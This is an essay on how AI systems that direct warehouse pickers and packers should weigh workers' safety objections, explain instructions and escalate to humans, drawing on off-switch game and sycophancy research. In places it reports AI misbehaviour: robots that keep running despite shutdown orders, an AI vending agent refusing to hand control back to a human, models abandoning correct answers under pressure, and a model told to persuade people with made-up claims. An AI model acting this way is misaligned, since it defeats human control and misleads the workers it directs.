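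With penalties, *p* rises to 2.9 per cent, so a manager looking only at the objections would think the policy had worked. The 60 hazards that workers no longer report wouldn't appear in the figures. Even a penalty that deterred only unfounded objections would do slightly worse than the cheaper check. But the check also has to be reliable. If a supervisor watching a camera missed one reported hazard in ten, the harm avoided would fall by $4,800.

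Canadian law allows penalties for work refusals only in narrow circumstances. According to *Health and Safety Legislation in Canada*, from CCOHS, the national centre for occupational health and safety, the Canada Labour Code lets employers discipline a worker who abuses the right to refuse, but only after all investigations and appeals have finished. HR Insider's *OHS work refusals* describes a rule that workers must repay the wages they received during a refusal if they knew it was unjustified. In Quebec, the employer must also wait until ten days after the final decision, according to CSN–Construction's *Droit de refus* (2024), a union poster. Because these rules distinguish lying from being mistaken, and a directing system can't tell what the picker knew, the system shouldn't impose any penalty itself.

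The AI can, however, make a false report less rewarding. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people who want different things and may mislead it about their preferences. It examines how far the losses people suffer from misleading the robot reduce their temptation to do so. Giving the picker another item straight away leaves her little to gain from a false report, without disadvantaging an honest picker.

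It is better for a deployer to estimate *p* from the place and the kind of hazard than from each worker's record of objections. Calculating it per worker would give frequent objectors fewer pauses. That would bring back the tally of objectors that keeps people quiet, and it would penalise anyone who works among the oldest racks.

False alarms may also wear out the people who respond to them. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that complies less with warnings as more of them prove false, and found that forecasters can sometimes do better by warning less often. In one case, where acting cost only 1 per cent of the potential loss, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning was about 30 per cent. But the benefit of raising the threshold fell below 5 per cent when confident forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms. Hazardous instructions are rare too,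 so a deployer has little reason, based on this model, to pause less often. A supervisor who has checked nineteen racks and found them all sound may still be slow to visit the twentieth, which is another reason to make checks easier.

### A threshold for efficiency

The calculation changes when nobody is in danger. Suppose the picker wants to collect the tins before the crisps. If she is right, deferring to her saves 40 seconds, and if she is wrong it loses 25. The average gain in seconds is:

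40*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 65*p* − 25

The average saving is positive when *p* is greater than 25/65, or about 38 per cent. The system should therefore sometimes accept her method even when she is more likely to be wrong than right, but it needs much better evidence to do so than to act on a report of danger. Accepting suggestions about the order of items saves an average of 7.5 seconds each if half of them are right, but wastes 5.5 seconds each if only three in ten are.

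One value of *p* won't suit every objection about efficiency. An Alibaba packer's switch to a smaller box, for example, deserves more weight than a switch to a larger one. The system can also often test an objection instead of guessing. If it can calculate in under a second how long the picker's preferred route would take, it should do that and compare the result with the time for its own route.

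Sometimes the only way to find out who is right is to try the worker's method, and this can be worthwhile even if she is probably wrong. Suppose one trial would settle the matter for the next 100 pickers. If her method is good, it would save 4,000 seconds in total, and if it is bad, the trial would waste 25 seconds once, so the trial is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.6 per cent. In practice one trial seldom settles anything, because picking times vary for many other reasons, but the potential saving is still a reason to say yes to new ideas more often than the 38 per cent threshold would suggest.

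Holding to the instruction can also take time. If the system needs 10 seconds to explain why it disagrees, the threshold for deferring drops to 15/65, or about 23 per cent. A deployer should be cautious about building in this adjustment, because workers would get their way more often by arguing for longer, and some language models already give way too easily. Benefits other than saving time also count. A picking order that takes five seconds longer may be better if it spares the picker's shoulder.

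### Adding caution and removing it

Suppose the system has closed the aisle because of one picker's report, and another picker wants to go in because she thinks the rack looks fine. The same danger threshold applies to her request, so the system should keep the aisle closed until the chance of a hazard falls below 1.25 per cent. Her word is enough only if it lowers the chance that far.

A second picker's opinion that the rack is safe isn't strong enough evidence to remove the safeguard. After the first report, the chance of a hazard was 5.7 per cent. If the second picker is as reliable as the others, she would see nothing wrong with 40 per cent of hazardous racks and 98 per cent of safe ones. Her opinion therefore reduces the chance of a hazard to about 2.4 per cent, which is still almost twice the threshold. If a third picker independently agreed with her, the chance would fall to about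 1 per cent. But pickers who are all behind on the same pace target and want the same short cut aren't independent. The system should therefore be willing to add caution on a worker's word alone, but should need more than that to remove a safeguard.

The law on cranes has the same asymmetry. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices* requires a crane operator to take signals only from the appointed signal person but to obey a stop signal from anyone. The federal rule for cranes in construction, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), also requires operators to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". J. J. Keller's *Signals general requirements* reproduces a related rule requiring anyone who notices a safety problem to give the stop signal. If the operator notices a problem and stops to discuss it with the signal person, work can't resume until both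 agree it has been resolved.

Offshore operations use a similar division. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* requires operators to let everyone stop work that creates an imminent risk, without fear of reprisal. But according to OSHAcademy's *Introduction to SEMS II*, only the person on the facility with "Ultimate Work Authority" can decide that the danger has passed. Regulators chose this division for places where a wrong restart can kill people, and work there can continue under it, though none of these rules applies to a picker's headset.

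It isn't always obvious which choice is more cautious. A picker might ask to walk along the forklift lane because she doesn't trust the rack beside the footpath, which would avoid one danger but expose her to another. The system should accept her doubt about the rack but keep her out of the forklift lane, either by letting her wait where she is or by sending her to a different aisle. A courier who objects to a flooded road should be able to stop, but the app shouldn't approve a U-turn across a motorway just because she says it is clear.

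### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a robot would let a person switch it off. It models a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, with some uncertainty about what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to allow or block its action, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A rational human allows the action only if it benefits her, so by waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with outcomes worth zero.

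Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot is considering a hotel booking whose value to its owner, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, Alice approves 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth an average of 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

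Applied to a warehouse, the game suggests that a system should be uncertain about the instructions it gives and treat a worker's refusal as evidence that the instruction is wrong. If the system is certain that its stock map is correct, it will treat every refusal as an obstacle.

The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is:

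incentive = *σ*² × (how closely the human's choice follows the action's value) − |*μ*| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The robot gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when the human chooses well. The term after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random.

Neth shows that a small chance of error can remove the robot's incentive to defer. If the robot believes that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40, while asking a perfectly reliable Alice and following her answer is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent, booking without asking is better. But Neth also shows that, under the standard assumptions, listening to Alice never lowers the robot's expected value if hearing her answer takes nothing away and the robot still makes its own choice. So a directing system should always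 consider what the worker says, even when it may not do as she asks.

The responses available to the human also matter. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, extends the game to 100 rounds. The human can only approve an action or tell the robot to shut down, and the robot has one harmful action and one useful one. If the robot proposes the harmful action and she tells it to shut down, it does better by staying on and proposing the useful one. Adding a "wait" option solves this, because she can then reject an action without ending the game. A picker needs the same option, so she can reject one stop without logging out.

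### When obedience depends on a good model

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human can only allow or stop an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives orders and a robot that can obey them or act on its own estimate of what she wants. If the human sometimes gives poor orders, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

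The difficulty is that the AI's model of what the human wants may be inaccurate. In simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models with too few features and others models with too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Those with extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

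They also propose a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain the orders it gets. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. A directing system could do something similar with workers' objections. Its route planner may have no variable for pallets or sore shoulders, so if the system repeatedly can't explain objections in one part of the building, it has reason to doubt the planner and give way more readily there.

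### When the person objecting isn't the one the system serves

These results assume that the robot serves the person who is objecting, so the two share a goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the human then has no incentive to lie. In a warehouse, however, the directing system serves the deployer, and the person objecting is the worker. The worker may want a rest that the deployer wouldn't allow, or the deployer may want a faster pace than the worker thinks is safe. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system pursuing the deployer's goals will have any reason to let the worker stop it.

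*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that serve one person while talking to another, such as a purchasing agent dealing with a vendor. The agent must stay loyal to its own side even if the vendor flatters it or invents a deadline. An AI trained for such loyalty could mistake a warehouse picker's warning for a bargaining tactic. Unlike the vendor, she can be crushed by a rack, and she has legal protections that the deployer can't waive. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the person who authorises an agent's action is often not the one who needs a remedy, and that the people affected rarely get a way to challenge it.

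The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant knows which type of code it has, and the user knows which operating system she is running. Running the wrong type loses 1 point in one case and 5 in the other, where it crashes her computer. An assistant that always asks first averages 1 point. One that asks only about the code that could crash the computer averages 1.75. This agrees with the thresholds, since caution is most valuable where an error does the most damage.

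Garber and colleagues also prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other side can make the decision alone. The picker could report the fallen pallet and let the software choose a new route, or the software could tell her about the truck at four o'clock and the empty slot and let her choose. A damaged rack is harder because she may not be able to describe what looks wrong. The proof also assumes that the two sides share a goal, so it doesn't show how much risk she should take for the deployer's benefit.

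### A right to stop whatever it costs

Many people would reject the danger threshold because they think a worker's right to stop shouldn't depend on whether stopping would do less harm than going ahead. The law largely supports this view. The *Canada Labour Code* (Government of Canada, 1985) lets an employee refuse an activity if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it endangers her or another employee, and she doesn't have to show that stopping would do less harm.

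The gaming example is a good argument for this view. Once enough workers make unfounded objections, the 120 who are right no longer get a pause under the cost rule. An honest picker under a buckled rack would lose her protection because of what her colleagues did, and she could do nothing about it. The deployer also chooses the figures in the calculation and keeps the savings, while she bears most of the harm if the figures are wrong.

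Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in a robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience depends on fewer parts working correctly, such as one small, verified module. On a headset, separate code could trigger a safety stop when the worker says "unsafe". This code wouldn't estimate *p*, *c* or *H*, and the language model couldn't override it.

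*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for building a similar priority into an AI's goals, using utilities that can rank one good so far above another that no amount of the lesser good makes up for losing the greater. If safety ranked above speed in this way, no number of saved seconds could justify any added risk of injury. Taken literally, this would stop the warehouse, since every pick carries some risk. The legal right avoids that result by requiring a reasonable belief in danger. This requirement is also a threshold, but it depends on what the worker has seen, however expensive the pause.

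According to OHS Insider, workers usually have no right to refuse work when refusing would put another person at risk, or when the hazard comes with the occupation, such as fire for a firefighter. Neither limit depends on how much output the employer would lose.

In the first illustrative case, where few objections are unfounded, both views lead to a pause. Their results differ when unfounded objections are common, and differ more when a pause is expensive. Suppose the picker reports a danger on a conveyor that costs $2,000 to stop, and *H* is still $400. The threshold is then 500 per cent, so an AI following the cost rule would never stop the conveyor, even if she were certain to be right. It would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $40,000 injury to save $2,000. A right to stop would let her refuse to go near the conveyor.

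The cost rule protects workers better when nobody objects. If a sensor indicates a 3 per cent chance that a rack is damaged, the system should close the aisle even though the picker hasn't noticed anything. A right that she has to exercise doesn't help her if she is unaware of the danger. Under the cost rule, the system would also pause for a vague remark such as "something's off," which might not amount to a reasonable belief in serious danger.

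A deployer can combine the right with the cost rule by treating the right as a minimum. Any report of danger would stop the worker's own task, without a calculation. The system would use the cost rule to add pauses that nobody had asked for, and to help decide how much other work to stop. For instance, if the picker and everyone else at risk can step clear of the conveyor, her right doesn't require the whole building to halt. With the invented figures, honouring every report in the gaming case would cost $2,500 more per 100,000 instructions than ignoring them all, or 2.5 cents per instruction. The $1 check would turn that loss into a gain.

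## When the AI should explain, and when it should hold to the instruction

When the system checks an objection, it will often find no reason to change the instruction but still have to answer a worker who has doubts. An explanation may persuade her, but it can do so even when her objection was right. If the system uses a language model, she may also persuade it that the instruction should change.

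### An explanation for someone with ten seconds

Suppose the screen at a packing station tells a packer to put a cast-iron pan into the box last, after a stack of plates. She asks why, since heavy things normally go at the bottom. The system could reply, "This sequence optimises stability and use of space." She can't check that against anything in front of her, and the system could give the same reply about any order.

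A better reply would be, "The pan slides in beside the plates, so they go first. The gap should be eight centimetres. If it's smaller, use the next box up." This gives her the reason, the fact it depends on and what would change the instruction. She can check the gap at a glance, and if the recorded size of the plates is wrong, she knows what to do. A headset speaking at 150 words a minute would take ten seconds to read this out. If that is too long, the system should drop the measurement before it drops the last sentence.

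Sometimes an instruction has no reason behind it. The software may have listed the items in the order they reached the station, and the pan happened to come last. In that case, the AI should say so and tell her she can pack the pan first.

A language model can hide this problem by producing a fluent reason even when it receives only the packing sequence and not the calculation behind it, and people may not notice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people one model's answers to hard science and maths problems. Some also saw that model's reasoning, and others saw a justification that a second model wrote afterwards. In 83 per cent of cases, people found the justification helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual reasoning. The packing software should therefore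 pass its reason and measurements to the language model, which should only put them into words. If the model receives no reason, it should tell the packer so.

For an unusual step, the system can include the reason in the instruction, as in "pan last, beside the plates." Workers don't need a reason for each of several hundred ordinary picks. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which people trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for information as needed than when it gave them a fixed series of explanations. If a worker objects because of danger, the explanation can wait until the worker is safe.

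### What makes people follow an algorithm

An explanation helps only if the worker's doubt is about the reason for the instruction. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment that Kohei Kawaguchi ran with a company that operates drinks vending machines around Tokyo. His algorithm used weekly sales to update its recommendations for which products to stock in each machine. It increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because most workers ignored it despite incentives to increase sales. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), they mainly blamed the extra work, which a better explanation of the algorithm's reasoning would not have reduced.

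Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict the sales of new products, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. Some workers then began to follow the algorithm, particularly the high performers, who had been the most likely to ignore it. HKUST (2023), a later summary, describes the improvement as slight. The equivalent at the packing station would be to let the packer enter the width of the gap and have the software recalculate.

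Letting people change the output had a larger effect in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016). They asked 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and offered them a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result.

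The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change it, 68 per cent when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles, and 71 per cent when they could adjust it by 10.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. Some of them also saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. As before, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The charts had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason for deployers to try giving workers a little more discretion before giving them more detailed explanations.

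People seem to follow advice from language models partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, participants mixed the recommendations of GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o with their own earlier choices. The advice changed how much risk they took but didn't detectably improve their returns for that risk. An investor can go halfway towards a recommendation, but a packer who compromises by putting the pan in the middle may break the plates. She needs choices that leave the rest of the plan intact, such as a larger box.

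Kawaguchi's workers could ignore the algorithm's advice, and the people in the other experiments were volunteers with no employer to answer to. The experiments therefore show what makes people willing to use an algorithm when they have a choice. They also suggest a way to manipulate workers. If a 2-percentile adjustment is nearly as attractive as a 10-percentile one, a deployer could win compliance by offering choices that change almost nothing. The packer's discretion should be wide enough to correct a real mistake. In the bike experiment, 68 people predicted demand better than the model did, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions, so people can sometimes improve on an algorithm when allowed to.

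### Talking a worker out of a correct objection

Fluency makes an explanation easy to follow, but it can also make a wrong one convincing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 420 students questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI adviser then disagreed with a correct answer that each student had given with, on average, 95 per cent confidence. Of the students, 17 per cent switched to the wrong answer when the adviser only stated it, and 42 per cent did when it could discuss the question with them for up to five minutes.

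The researchers had told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A directing system should have no such instructions. A packer looking at a gap also has better evidence than a student trying to remember physics. But a picker who thinks a rack "doesn't look right" is closer to the student's position, because she may not be able to say what is wrong.

Students became more sceptical of a bad adviser only if they learned the correct answers. Each student consulted the adviser on four questions before a final one. Among those who learned the correct answer each time, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent in conversation on the final question, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

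Warehouse workers get this feedback mostly where they need it least. If the software sends a picker to an empty slot, she finds out within seconds. If it convinces her that a bent rack is safe, the rack will probably hold anyway, and she will never learn that she was right to object. After a few such episodes, she could come to trust the system about safety, where its mistakes are most dangerous.

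Explanations can also help people. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent after they read an AI's analysis. But the most common pattern of influence was deference to the AI as an authority, found in 58.9 per cent of the cases the researchers coded, and deference helps only when the AI is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

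Arguments on both sides may do less harm. Palod and colleagues had their participants judge whether the AI's answers were correct, when half of them were wrong:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments in favour made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding the arguments against helped them reject wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so differences of this size could be chance. The result still gives some support to the last sentence of the reply about the pan, which briefly tells the packer how the instruction could be wrong, though nobody seems to have tested a version that short.

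A worker may also give too little weight to what only she knows. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people with private information weighed AI advice naively. It also cites research by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases. A directing system could give similar warnings, such as telling the packer that nobody has measured this item, so that she knows to trust her own eyes about the gap.

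Before giving its own reason, the system should ask what the worker has seen, and it shouldn't argue with her about anything she can see and it can't. It should explain once. It shouldn't praise her to win her over, since Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### How easily language models give way

Language models have the opposite weakness too. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how four commercial models responded to a persistent user who was wrong. Another AI played the user and made up a new argument at each turn. In one set of 100 conversations, the user's opening question contained a false assumption, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In the other set, it contained a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or the stereotype.

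| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2 to 8 per cent of conversations in which the model never gave the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, so its results may be biased. The five-turn figures are more relevant than the 25-turn ones, because a picker won't argue with a headset for 25 turns about a single item. Five turns allow the user only four challenges, which a frustrated worker could make in a minute.

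Where Tang and colleagues could read these models' reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed cases in which a model gave way. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, but a deployer can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore feelings, because in a warehouse "I'm exhausted" may be the most important fact in the conversation.

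It is hard to say whether newer models do better, because the tests differ. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers. Most of the SPINE figures also fall within that range, but SPINE's users argued for longer. Greater capability doesn't reliably help. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model o3 gave way to false pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18 per cent compared with 13 per cent), though GPT-4.1 may have looked firmer only because it already agreed with so much. The same paper found that adding agent software around a model made the problem worse, and a system that directs workers is software of that kind.

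Giving way is sometimes useful, because the model may have been wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models could reply in full, they dropped 4 to 20 per cent of their right answers and corrected 34 to 50 per cent of their wrong ones. When Lee cut the replies short, the models corrected far fewer mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026), however, reports that empty challenges led models to drop right answers but not to correct wrong ones, so the benefit may depend on the model and the set-up. A headset could at least let the model reason at length in text before speaking a short reply.

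Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. One of Lee's models dropped 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If a directing system behaved the same way and workers questioned 1,000 instructions, 950 of them sound, it would drop about 129 sound instructions and correct about 22 bad ones. At these rates, reconsidering helps overall only if fewer than 76 per cent of the questioned instructions are sound.

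The rates come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only illustrative, but they suggest that the system shouldn't change an ordinary instruction just because a worker asks "are you sure?" It should ask what the worker has seen and change the instruction if the answer gives it a reason to. If a worker reports danger, the system still stops the task without first weighing the report.

Telling the model to behave this way may not be enough. Lee added a system prompt that told one model not to change its answer without a reason, but this made no measurable difference. Altering the model's internal activity stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also nearly stopped it from correcting wrong ones. It would be more dependable for the surrounding software to require a new fact, such as "gap is six centimetres", before it changes the packing plan.

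The software also has to check that fact where it can, because a plausible argument is more likely to mislead a model than a bare assertion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong answers with three kinds of justification. The most convincing kind, which came from another model's genuine mistakes, reduced performance by 34 per cent, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the other two.

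When the system holds to an instruction, it should say so plainly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that models often bury a correction among hedges and words of agreement, and reports that the phrasing affects how well they correct people's beliefs. A picker who has gone to the wrong aisle needs to hear "You're in fifteen. Fourteen is one to your left." If the reply begins by praising her question, she may walk off before she hears the correction.

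### When a worker wants to skip a safeguard

Holding to the instruction matters most when the worker wants to remove a protection. Suppose a box jams in a conveyor. Before the packer clears it, she has to lock the machine out, which means cutting the power and putting her own padlock on the switch so that nobody can restart the conveyor while her hands are inside. The lockout takes four minutes and the jam would take five seconds to clear, so she asks the AI to let her skip the lockout.

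The system should first restate the safeguard, "Lock the conveyor out before you reach in," and give the reason once, "Someone at the other end could restart it." It should then withhold the next step, which here is how to free the box, until it has confirmation that the lock is on. It should also offer to bring in a human for the worker, "I can get the shift lead now if something's wrong with the lock." If she asks again, it can repeat the safeguard and the offer, but it shouldn't look for new arguments, because each further round gives a language model another chance to give in.

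The confirmation should come from outside the conversation, such as from a sensor on the switch. A camera whose images are read by a language model would be a poor substitute. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that read images. On average, a user's plain false statement led them to give a wrong answer 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 45.1 per cent for an appeal to authority and 39.8 per cent for social pressure. A packer who said "the lock's on" might lead such a model to confirm this even when the image showed otherwise. Requiring her to scan a tag is better, although workers who print copies of shelf barcodes to avoid walking could copy the tag too.

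The system should also find out why she wants to skip the step. If the four minutes count against her rate, the deployer is paying her to take the risk and should stop counting them. If the padlock is missing, someone should get her one. If she says the lockout point cuts power to the wrong conveyor, she is reporting a danger, and the system should stop the job and get someone to check.

Rest breaks are less clear-cut. A van driver who skips one may fall asleep and kill someone, so the app should withhold deliveries until the break is over. A picker who wants to work through her break so she can leave early is mostly risking her own health, and whether she may give up the break depends on local law and the deployer's policy. If the break is compulsory, the system should tell her that taking it won't affect her rate and give her no picks until it ends. If it is optional, the system can remind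 her once and then respect her answer.

A courier paid by the delivery loses pay when the app withholds work, and she may want to skip the break because she can't afford it. An app that enforces unpaid rest makes her safer on the road at her own expense, and a deployer that requires the break for safety has a good reason to pay for it.

### Intelligent disobedience and its limits

Mirsky proposes that AI systems should sometimes refuse human instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to cross in front of a car. She calls this intelligent disobedience, and builds on five steps that she and Peter Stone set out in earlier work. Applied to the conveyor, the system would:

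1. Keep a standing goal, which is that nobody gets hurt.
2. Work out what the packer wants now, which is to clear the jam.
3. Infer how she plans to do it, which is by reaching in with the power on.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with either goal.
5. Resolve the conflict by suggesting another way, asking a question or, if necessary, refusing.

The fifth step is more useful if it comes early. Mirsky describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing he can't manage. The robot should suggest another route at the turn, before they reach the crossing. Similarly, a directing system could send the packer to fetch her padlock as soon as a sensor detects the jam.

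The proposal assumes that a human gives the orders and the AI carries them out, but when an AI directs workers, those roles are usually reversed. A picker who refuses to climb a damaged rack is like the guide dog, because she has seen the danger and won't obey. The AI is in that position only when a worker asks it for something, such as to skip the lockout and give the next step.

For now, Mirsky also limits the idea to cases where the AI and the human fully share their objectives. A guide dog doesn't care how many streets its handler crosses in an hour, but a deployer may care a great deal about how many boxes a packer closes. The system is protecting the packer only if it would protect her in the same way when that slowed production. If it enforces a lockout but overlooks skipped breaks in a busy week, its firmness serves the deployer.

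Mirsky's other limits carry over more easily. Designers should define in advance where the AI may refuse, and humans should keep ultimate control over it. Her more autonomous examples include a car that breaks the speed limit during a passenger's medical crisis, but a directing system needs nothing like that. It shouldn't take control of the worker, but it should be able to withhold its help. A deployer can't assume that a model will do even that. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found that more than half of twelve models followed instructions in ways that left them open to exploitation, and that a single new release could change how compliant a model was.

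Holding firm becomes coercion when the system goes beyond withholding its help and uses something the worker needs as leverage. It may decline to tell the packer how to free the box, but it must not threaten her shifts, keep her logged in or stop her from going to the toilet until she agrees. It also should not wear her down by repeating the request, telling her she is letting her team down or reminding her how often she has objected.

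The same limits apply when the instruction exists only to save time. Suppose the packer has heard why the pan goes in last and the gap is the right size, but she still doesn't want to pack it last. The employer is entitled to choose the packing order, so the system can tell her that the instruction stands and record her reason. If she still refuses, more argument from the software won't settle it, so a person should decide what happens next.

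## When to bring in a human, and what happens in the meantime

The directing system has to choose whom to call, because a picker who reports a damaged rack needs someone to go and look at it, while a packer who still disagrees with an instruction after hearing the reason for it needs someone who can change it. The system also has to tell that person enough to decide, and give the worker something safe to do until they answer.

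### Five reasons to call a person

The times in this table are suggestions for a warehouse, and a deployer would have to adjust them to the size of the building and the number of staff.

| Trigger | Who should decide | How fast | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported danger the system can't check | A trained person who can inspect the spot | Reply in 1 minute, arrive in 10 | The worker moves clear and work there stops |
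| A second objection after an explanation | The shift supervisor | 5 minutes | The worker sets the task aside |
| A legal or moral concern | Whoever is responsible for that rule, such as a food safety manager | Before the goods leave the building | The worker sets the item aside |
| Two workers' reports that conflict | Someone who can go and look | 10 minutes | The more cautious report stands |
| Any request for a person | Anyone on shift who can overrule the system | Reply in 1 minute, talk in 5 | The worker takes other work or waits |

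Having a human decide does little to protect workers if that human mainly cares about output. Workers at a candle factory reported that a supervisor told them "if you leave, you're more than likely to be fired", according to OnLabor. A tornado then hit the building and killed at least eight workers. So a shift supervisor who is responsible for the day's orders shouldn't be the only person able to reopen an aisle. The picker should also be able to reach a safety representative without going through the headset.

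The same conflict of interest can arise when a worker's concern is legal. If a picker won't send out-of-date food, the supervisor who needs the truck to leave at four is the wrong person to decide whether it ships. The picker can set the item aside so that the rest of the order can go while the food safety manager decides.

Two conflicting reports may both be true. If one picker says a pallet is blocking aisle fourteen and another says the aisle is clear, someone may have moved the pallet between the two reports, or the pickers may have looked from opposite ends. The system should compare the times of the reports and the pickers' positions before it sends anyone.

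A worker who asks for a person shouldn't have to give a reason. The system can ask whether anyone is in danger, to judge how urgent the call is, but it shouldn't try to solve the problem first. As with the word "unsafe", separate code should place the call, because a language model may decide that it isn't necessary. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break an AI purchasing agent called Vendo. One asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. That may have been the right answer to a journalist with no authority over it. But a picker who wants to talk to her supervisor is asking for much less, and a model shouldn't be able to refuse her.

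The system should also have no reason to avoid calling people. Vendo's developer, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, also runs vending machines managed by AI agents. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that staff may help an agent with ordering and restocking "for a fee". The fee gives an agent that tries to make a profit a reason not to ask for help. A deployer that counted supervisors' time against a directing system's efficiency target would create the same incentive, and workers would bear the consequences.

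### The handover message

A supervisor who receives only "picker 212 needs assistance" has to start the conversation again. For the damaged rack, the system could send her this:

- **Instruction:** Pick six cases of oil from aisle fourteen, slot twenty-six, second level.
- **Objection:** At 10:42 the picker said, "That rack's bent. I'm not going up."
- **Evidence:** The impact log has no entry for this rack. No camera covers the upright. Another picker skipped the slot at 10:15 and gave no reason.
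- **Present state:** The picker is clear of the rack. The aisle is closed, and three other picks there are on hold. The order is due on the four o'clock truck.

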